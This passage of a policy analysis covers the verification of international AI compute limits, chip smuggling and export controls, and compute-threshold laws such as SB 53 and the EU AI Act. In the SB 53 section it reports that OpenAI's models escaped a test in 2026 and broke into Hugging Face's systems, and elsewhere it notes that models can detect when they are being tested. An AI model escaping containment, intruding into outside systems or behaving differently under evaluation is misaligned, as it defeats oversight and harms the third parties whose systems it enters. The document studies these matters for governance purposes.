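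A secret project is more likely to be reported if it employs more people. If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92% with 500 people and 22% with 50. The 0.5% is invented, and a state could reduce the chance of a report by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people.

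### How ready the methods are

Ansari's ratings cover most of these methods. Baker and colleagues assess the methods that rely on people.

| Method | State of readiness |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Power and workload monitoring | Usable at cooperative sites, untested against deception |
| Chip registry, location checks by software | Need engineering |
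| Slow outside connections | Need engineering |
| Sealed computation | On sale, but not secure enough for a treaty |
| Re-running logged work | Proposed, needs research |
| Tamper-proof network monitors | Designed, no working prototype |
| Meters and off-switches inside chips | Designed, no working prototype |
| Training that starts only if several governments approve | Proposed, speculative |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. Scher and Thiergart also think most methods need years of research, but that inspectors with enough access can often do without the missing technology, much of which is meant to protect secrets. Two governments willing to let foreign inspectors read their companies' code could start verification sooner than two that insist on sealed computers. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, they could have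 the power switched off, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as a reliable last resort.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion while assuming that algorithms improve quickly and that training across many sites works almost as well as training at one.

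Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of checks: security features in chips, network taps, other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance by itself. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. In practice, some failures would be linked. A secret site full of older chips might escape all the hardware checks, leaving the other side to depend on intelligence and whistleblowers.

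Both countries also have to trust the equipment, so it helps if both take part in developing it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by a group that included Chinese and Western scholars, examines how the two countries could research verification together. It calls for more testing and for talks with officials and companies.

### How newer training methods make checking harder

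Distributed training lets a developer split a forbidden run into pieces that look legal. The language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could disguise a run of that size as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty begins to require approval. If the developer rented chips from several cloud companies, none of them would see the whole run unless they shared their records. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

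Developers also get more of a model's ability from work that looks like inference. Reinforcement learning, for example, requires the model to generate huge numbers of answers. Groups of chips with slow outside connections could produce those answers and send them to another site for the learning step. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it spend longer on each problem, which involves no training.

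A rule against large training runs would miss much of this. To enforce a broader rule, inspectors would have to check what people ask models to do. AI companies already run automatic filters on users' requests, and inspectors could use similar software instead of reading every conversation. But the companies would have to prove that the filters covered every chip, and users might evade the filters by disguising forbidden work.

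### Searching for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, if nobody is hiding them. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

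Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to visit them all. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

A government that tried to hide a site could probably do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be hard to conceal. Even 10,000 H100s running at half speed would exceed MIRI's training limit in a little over two days. The 90-day run on 20,000 H100s described earlier would take 18 days on 100,000.

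The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But inspectors would need to find ever smaller sites as algorithms improve.

### Verifying limits on research

Research into better algorithms is even easier to hide. Scher cites a study of the techniques behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or with about 10²¹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s at half speed would take about three days to do that much computation. MIRI's draft treaty would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored.

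However, many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands, so researchers eventually need a large cluster to test them. Scher therefore recommends that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for unfamiliar methods. These inspections would make it hard for anyone to use the results of secret research on the largest computers, but they would not stop the research itself, and a secret project could still use its own chips.

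Scher lists 28 ways to verify compliance with limits on AI research. At known AI companies, software could read code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations. Full-time auditors could work on site, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements, although models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. For secret projects, Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

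A legal ban would itself discourage most researchers and investors. Scher informally guesses that worldwide effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though this may not apply to secret government projects. Automation makes a ban harder to verify, since copies of an AI are easier to hide than human experts and don't become whistleblowers unless designed to. On the other hand, inspectors could monitor AIs doing research much more closely than human researchers would tolerate. Scher also warns that governments could use some of these methods for political repression.

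### How much computing power a covert project could have

In *AI 2040*, inspectors locate 98.5% of the world's AI chips. Researchers using open sources have traced about 78% to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave around a million chips, or 5% of the present total, unaccounted for. Plan A therefore relies on governments using their legal powers to reduce the missing share from 5% to 1.5%. This seems possible if both governments cooperate, but neither can be sure that the other is keeping honest records.

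In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the missing 1.5% would be 3 million. A single project would probably not hold them all. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. Its median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before subtracting any that inspectors later find. The covert project described in the scenario has about 500,000.

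The earlier claim is that the covert project's illegal research would have about 30 times less compute than one leading lab, not 30 times less than the world total of 200 million.

| What the covert project's 500,000 is compared with | H100-equivalents | Times larger |
|---|---|---|
| All AI compute in the world | 200 million | 400 |
| Compute used for AI research and development | About 100 million | 200 |
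| One leading lab before the deal | About 15 million, implied by the "30 times" claim | 30 |

A leading lab would need about 15 million H100-equivalents by 2029 for the figures to agree. OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of 2025, so it would have to double its stock roughly once a year, which is plausible.

The ratio of 30 is the best guide to the danger, because it compares the project with a company that might soon have built the forbidden system. If compute needs kept halving every eight months, the covert project could match that company's pre-deal position after

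8 months × log₂ 30 ≈ 39 months.

With the median 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it would take only about 27 months. To delay that point from 2029 to 2040, the deal would have to cut the rate of improvement in the algorithms available to the project by more than two-thirds.

The research limits therefore strongly affect the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 10% chance that a covert project reaches the level of the best experts undetected before 2040. At the old pace of progress, inspectors who found half the hidden chips would delay the project by only eight months. If the deal halved that pace, the 39 months would become 78. Even if inspectors were very good at finding chips, the project could still use the methods that Plan A makes public.

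Such a project would also be hard to power. Half a million H100s would need about 500 megawatts, though newer chips need less for the same work. In the scenario, China builds the site under a hydroelectric dam. Astral Codex Ten's estimate that such a project would take more than a decade to become decisive therefore depends on assumptions about concealment, as well as on the research limits and the number of hidden chips.

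### How long it would take, and what a pilot could prove

If governments agreed, they could have inspectors, cameras and whistleblower programmes in place within months. Plan A's monitoring equipment could be ready in a year or two, and the AI Futures Project expects it to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install separate monitoring devices after only several months of focused work, but they acknowledge that many questions about doing so at scale are unanswered.

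Meters built into chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work began in January 2027, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Even then, if the world's stock of chips had doubled every year during those last four years, one-sixteenth would still be older chips without meters. Ansari also warns that China may build up its own chip industry in the meantime, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include meters.

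An agreement signed soon would therefore have to begin with intrusive inspections and later add technology that protects secrets. If the two countries waited for that technology, their AI systems might become dangerous before it was ready.

Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes in which experts try to defeat the checks. An AI company could volunteer one data centre, and engineers from both countries could try to run forbidden jobs there without the inspectors noticing. If 100 independent attempts all failed, the inspectors could be 95% confident that the same kinds of attempt would succeed less than about 3% of the time. The pilot would also show how often the equipment raised false alarms, how much it slowed the chips and whether it leaked secrets. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for methods that detect training from power use.

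A separate exercise could test whether inspectors can find hidden sites. One agency would conceal clusters of different sizes in its own country, and another would look for them using satellite images, electricity records and informants. This would give a better estimate of the smallest site inspectors can find, though a government might keep its best hiding methods for a real covert project.

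## Whether chip export controls raise or lower catastrophic risk

Some of the hidden chips that inspectors would have to find are already in China, smuggled there in violation of American export controls. These controls have been in force since 2022, so there is more evidence about them than about any proposed treaty. People who fear an AI catastrophe still disagree about whether the controls make one less likely.

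### The rules since 2022

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell there. The department restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July. In December 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the Commerce Department began considering individual applications in January 2026. Washington still bans sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200.

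The US tightened its export controls again late in 2026. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres abroad, which the rules generally allowed. In November, the Commerce Department ordered data centres that serve such customers to identify them, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that exporters also now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

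On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three more bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt similar rules.

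### How many chips smugglers have moved

*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress in early December that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. Any estimate of the number has to be built from scattered cases. An early CNAS estimate was 140,000 chips for 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a later figure by combining two estimates of the same total. The first starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 describe missing or diverted chips equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that amount. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company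 Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

Epoch AI reduces these numbers because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of the total, but the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This method gives a median estimate of about 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

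The second estimate starts with the grey market inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It adds roughly a fifth for chips that buyers import themselves. The result is about 700,000 chips.

Blending the two gives 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI puts the chips that China bought legally or made itself at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so the smuggled share of China's compute would be

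smuggled ÷ (smuggled + 1.2 million).

| Estimate | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | 57% |

The true range may be even wider. Averaging two estimates narrows the range, which is reasonable only if their errors are largely unrelated, and both estimates rely partly on the same news reports. It is clearer that smuggling grew. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers moved on to Blackwell chips. Recent arrests may have reduced the flow since.

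These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents with those chips included. A second analyst estimated 2.8 million based on how much compute Chinese AI services seem to need. That method involved a lot of guesswork, so the close match is weaker evidence than it appears.

### What China can make for itself

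Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Huawei gets some of it from foreign stockpiles and smugglers. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

China's production of AI chips is limited more by memory than by processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if it devoted all its advanced production to them. Most of these could not become finished AI chips without enough memory. Restrictions on memory and the equipment for making it may therefore hold China back more than any other part of the controls. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production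 grows towards 2030.

Huawei's AI chip output is growing quickly, but Nvidia's is growing faster. TrendForce summarises a projection, described as highly optimistic by its own source, in which Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027. Even on those figures, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to the 2% given earlier.

Huawei, however, expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that domestic chips make up more than half of the Chinese market. But that market is small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing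 power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling.

Chinese developers have complained about the chip shortage themselves. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model's world knowledge lagged behind that of leading American models because DeepSeek had trained it with less compute. I take these statements fairly seriously because, although developers have some reason to blame their shortcomings on chips, they have little reason to advertise a weakness to customers.

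### How the controls could lower the risk

The most direct benefit is that fewer developers can reach the most dangerous level of AI at the same time. The earlier example of a 1% monthly risk limit gave three companies a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year and a half. A fourth company running the same risk would raise that to

1 − 0.99⁷² ≈ 52%.

Chip export controls do not constrain the three American companies that lead the field, and they delay Chinese developers without stopping them. A delay lowers total risk only if safety methods improve in the meantime and the Chinese developers then use them.

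The delay may be substantial. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers what would happen if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so China's compute would grow from about 1.9 million H100-equivalents to 4.9 million. With frontier training compute doubling every six months, that is worth

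6 months × log₂(4.9 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 8 months.

This is an upper estimate, because Chinese developers can make up for some of the missing chips by copying American models.

The controls can also give the leader more room to slow down. There is good evidence that they help preserve an American lead, but very little evidence that anyone would use that lead to improve safety. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott saying at the December hearing that "Losing this race is not an option." Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supported strict controls and also wanted to rein in AI development at home, but the controls themselves don't require American companies to show restraint.

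A third possible benefit of the controls is that Washington could offer chips in return for Chinese cooperation on AI safety. It has not yet tried this. The reported conditions for H200 sales cover payment, security and supply, but include no Chinese commitment on AI safety.

Beijing's response also casts doubt on how much it would concede to get chips. It restricted imports of the H200, and around 600,000 of them were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). They would have increased China's compute by nearly a third. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these older chips to China in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them. China's government had come to limit H200 sales more than America's did. Beijing might still value Blackwell chips or chipmaking equipment more highly.

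### How the controls could raise the risk

The controls could make China race harder. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that in July Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains. But this objection doesn't show that the controls are making China spend more on AI or take greater risks. Trump and Xi also kept meeting during 2026. The clearest sign of strain is Trump's suggestion that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

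There is better evidence that the controls encourage a Chinese chip industry that foreigners can't monitor. American Affairs reports that competition over AI and the need to replace American hardware now drive much of China's effort to build its own chipmaking tools. In April 2026, DeepSeek announced a move to Huawei chips, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI ascent leaves Trump stark choice*. Huang, whose company Nvidia would profit from looser rules, argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). But Beijing has itself done much to protect that market by turning away Nvidia's chips. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) adds that China had made self-sufficiency a priority for many years. The controls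 probably sped up a project that Beijing would have pursued anyway.

This matters most for a later treaty. American officials can ask Nvidia and TSMC for sales records, but only the Chinese government can give them access to Huawei's. The Chip Security Act would not help, since it would track only chips that leave the United States. Inspectors could visit Huawei's factories once China signed, but they would struggle to establish how many chips those factories had already made.

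Smuggling creates a similar problem because it hides where chips are. Chips that Nvidia sells legally have known buyers, but smugglers use shell companies to conceal where theirs go. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, more than the 500,000 that the secret Chinese project uses in *AI 2040*. A government would first have to gather the smuggled chips from many companies, and they will gradually wear out, but export controls have still made some of the compute in China harder to find.

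Scarcity could also push Chinese developers to find methods that need fewer chips. If they publish these methods, everyone can use them, and all compute controls become weaker. DeepSeek's cheap R1 model is the usual example. However, American companies also save a lot of money by using chips efficiently, and researchers need chips to test new methods, so a shortage could slow the search as easily as speed it up. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

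The last danger is a conflict over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* argues that the United States remains exposed to a disruption in Taiwan's chip supply while China is becoming less so. If China could not buy Taiwan's best chips anyway, it would lose less by blockading the island, and the blockade would deprive American companies of far more compute than Chinese ones. Some opponents of the controls add that the United States has already imposed on China a kind of restriction it usually keeps for aggressors, so it has less left to threaten if China does attack. Both arguments are plausible, but there is no direct evidence that chip policy has changed Chinese plans for Taiwan. China's claim to the island is much older than the AI industry, and a war would do China a great deal of harm besides the loss of chips.

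### Trust or leverage

People who want an international pause disagree about the controls. Some would relax them now. They argue that if superintelligence may be close, competition between the United States and China is the main obstacle to a pause, and the two governments need to build trust in the field where the controls are most hostile. They think restricting China alone makes sense only for someone confident that an American superintelligence would be safe.

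They also expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently behind. Chinese leaders describe their country's history as a recovery from a century of humiliation by more advanced powers, and they have seen China catch up in one technology after another. An acceptable deal would therefore set the same ceiling for both countries, and the United States would have to wait at that ceiling until China reached it. The larger the American lead, the more the United States would give up by signing.

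Supporters of the controls reply that China has little reason to negotiate for chips it can get without making concessions. They argue that it has more to gain from a deal when it expects to lose the race, and that the promise of chips gives it another reason to accept inspections. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement offers chips in exchange for inspections. Relaxing the controls before a deal would also give China more compute immediately, while any gain in trust would be uncertain.

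The invented payoffs from the earlier race example show that both sides have a point. Suppose that a world of shared power is worth 0.5, so that a deal is worth 0.45 to each country. To a country with a chance *p* of winning, a race is worth

0.08 + 0.42*p*.

The country that is behind in the AI race always does better by signing a deal, while the leader prefers to race once its chance of winning passes about 88%. Export controls that lengthen the American lead therefore make China more willing to sign and the United States less willing. They help most when the lead is large enough to worry China but too small to make the United States sure of winning.

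The Cold War offers examples for both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet arsenal had nearly caught up. But they had signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads. The easing of chip controls in 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle the matter either. It was a poor test of whether easing builds trust, because it was partial and hard to rely on, and a poor test of whether controls give leverage, because Washington asked for nothing on AI safety in return.

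### How the answer depends on the aim

The case for the controls is strong for someone who mainly wants the United States to stay ahead. China is short of chips, its factories can't yet make up the difference, and its developers say the shortage holds them back. The most useful improvements would be to stop smuggling and keep restricting memory and chipmaking equipment. Amodei takes this position and opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

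The case for export controls is weaker for someone who wants more time before anyone builds superintelligence. The controls do not slow the American companies most likely to build it first, and may speed them up. Memory and packaging capacity are scarce, so some of what Nvidia doesn't use for Chinese orders can go into chips for American customers. The controls gain time only if the US government also makes American companies slow down, in which case several extra months of lead could be very valuable.

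If the goal is an agreement with China, the design of the controls matters more than how strict they are. A president must be able to lift a restriction to bargain with it. The AI Overwatch Act would make that harder by writing an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales into law, although the ban's expiry would give the two governments a natural date to negotiate around. Washington could then offer to sell chips that report their location in return for inspections of Chinese data centres and factories. China would gain compute, but the United States would know where more of it was. Beijing might refuse, as it did with the H200. If it refused chips offered on the condition that both countries accept an equal limit, that would be much stronger evidence of its intentions than the H200 refusal.

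## What legal duties triggered by training compute achieved from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have written laws that apply to developers whose training runs pass a compute threshold. Unlike export controls, which restrict who can buy chips, these laws require reporting, publication or testing, and none caps training compute. They are the best test so far of whether governments can use the size of a training run to decide which models to watch.

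| Law | Threshold | Main duties | In force | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report training plans, security and safety tests to the government | October 2023 | Set by the Defense Production Act | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ FLOP and a cost above $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut models down, yearly audits | Never | 10% of the training compute's cost, 30% for repeat violations | Vetoed September 2024 |
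| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety frameworks and model reports, report incidents | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Enacted |
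| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 | Civil fines | Enacted |

### A federal order that lasted fifteen months

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set reporting duties for AI companies and owners of computing clusters. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or planned to, had to tell the government how it protected the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s, had to report them.

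In January 2024 the White House said it was using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make developers report. The government kept the reports confidential. By outside estimates, no model released before the executive order ended was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the main threshold may have applied only to plans and unreleased models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to create a permanent system of quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

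The order's detailed rules never took effect, so Ansari is too generous in arguing that it showed compute-based reporting to be administratively workable. Ansari does accept that nobody tested whether companies with a reason to mislead would submit accurate and complete reports.

Another federal threshold, in the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, lasted an even shorter time. It was also set at 10²⁶ FLOP, in this case to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Commerce Department abandoned the framework in May, two days before companies had to start complying.

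### California's move from liability to disclosure

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have done much more than collect information. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $100 million, and some modified versions of those models if the extra training cost more than $10 million. Developers would have needed a way to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the bill also placed duties on companies that provide compute, unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

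Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped most of the earlier bill's duties. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, calls the first a liability law and the second a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report when it releases a model above the threshold. If it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not set a standard for the framework. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers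 must simply explain whether and how they manage such risks.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published voluntary safety policies by mid-2024, so SB 53 mostly turned an existing practice into a duty. The duty still has some value, because a company that breaks its own published policy may now be breaking the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in this way by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its policy required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the policy required them only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Only California's Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53, so the Midas Project cannot do so itself.

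The largest fine is also small, at $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. The smallest companies that have to publish a framework have $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day.

There is no public count of the incidents reported in the law's first year, because the California Legislature exempted companies' incident reports from the state's public records law and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

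SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. The main categories are deaths or injuries, catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An intrusion that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion may not qualify as a reportable incident. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

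*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later, which would make light duties reasonable at first. But it also shows that much was still undecided in November 2026, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as built, like California's, on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither law has a compliance record yet because their duties begin in January 2027. The Illinois audits may prove the most useful addition, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its framework.

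### The European Union's lower threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model below it based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users.

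These duties began in August 2025, but models already on sale in the EU then have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. The clearest early result is a voluntary code of practice that sets out how companies can meet the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that sign send their safety frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, so outsiders see only part of what they file. However, the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would make it easier than in California to check which companies are covered.

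Both the EU and California rely on developers to work out their own training compute. Ansari observes that no government has an independent way to check the figures or to find out whether a company has left out a training run.

### Leading models that fall below the American threshold

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of them had set new performance records. "In many cases they used considerably less," Kaplan wrote, as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion.

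Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining toward its compute threshold. Most of these models still appear to fall below that threshold, because Kaplan's figure already includes the later training, as Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified.

There may be exceptions. Under SB 53, a developer that builds a new model by modifying an old one has to include the compute that went into the old one. If the original training took 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and two later rounds took 2 × 10²⁵ each, the total is

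(7 + 2 + 2) × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

and the latest version counts as a frontier model although no single round came close. Kaplan's statement doesn't settle whether Anthropic added up its models' histories in this way. A model trained from scratch on a larger model's answers is harder to classify, because the law does not clearly count the larger model's training.

SB 53 counts operations without adjusting for numerical precision. The 90-day run on 20,000 H100s described at the beginning would therefore exceed the threshold with 8-bit numbers but not with 16-bit ones.

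Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, had estimated that the first Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After Kaplan's disclosure, he guessed that Anthropic had used half the chip time he had assumed, and 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Each change halves the count, which leaves about 7.5 × 10²⁵. Nesov is an outsider who follows these models closely, and his first estimate had wrongly put them above the legal threshold.

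The table compares the thresholds with four cases. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates and may be too high for the same reasons.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above the states' 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Probably, for the larger ones | No |
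| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

DeepSeek-V3 is the most awkward case for the EU. It used less than a third of the compute that triggers the presumption of systemic risk, yet it was the base for R1, the DeepSeek model that surprised American officials in January 2025. The Commission could still designate such a model individually.

Anthropic almost certainly remains subject to SB 53. According to the National Law Review, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the threshold, and Nesov thinks the largest Claude models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic therefore has to publish a safety framework. But the duties mostly concern frontier models, and training a large model does not extend them to a company's smaller ones. SB 53 would not require a report on a record-setting Claude model that used 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic publishes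 reports on its models anyway, but a company that trained only efficient models could stay outside all three state laws, regardless of its revenue.

Executive Order 14110 would also not have covered the smaller Claude models, but its cluster rule would have covered any company with a large enough data centre. A rule based on facility size still applies when the owner learns to train good models with less compute.

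### Criticism of thresholds and their use as a first filter

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, made an early and detailed case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data and training methods let small models overtake larger ones, and a finished model can improve by spending longer on each problem, without using more training compute. She therefore expected fixed thresholds to fail, and suggested thresholds that adjust as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

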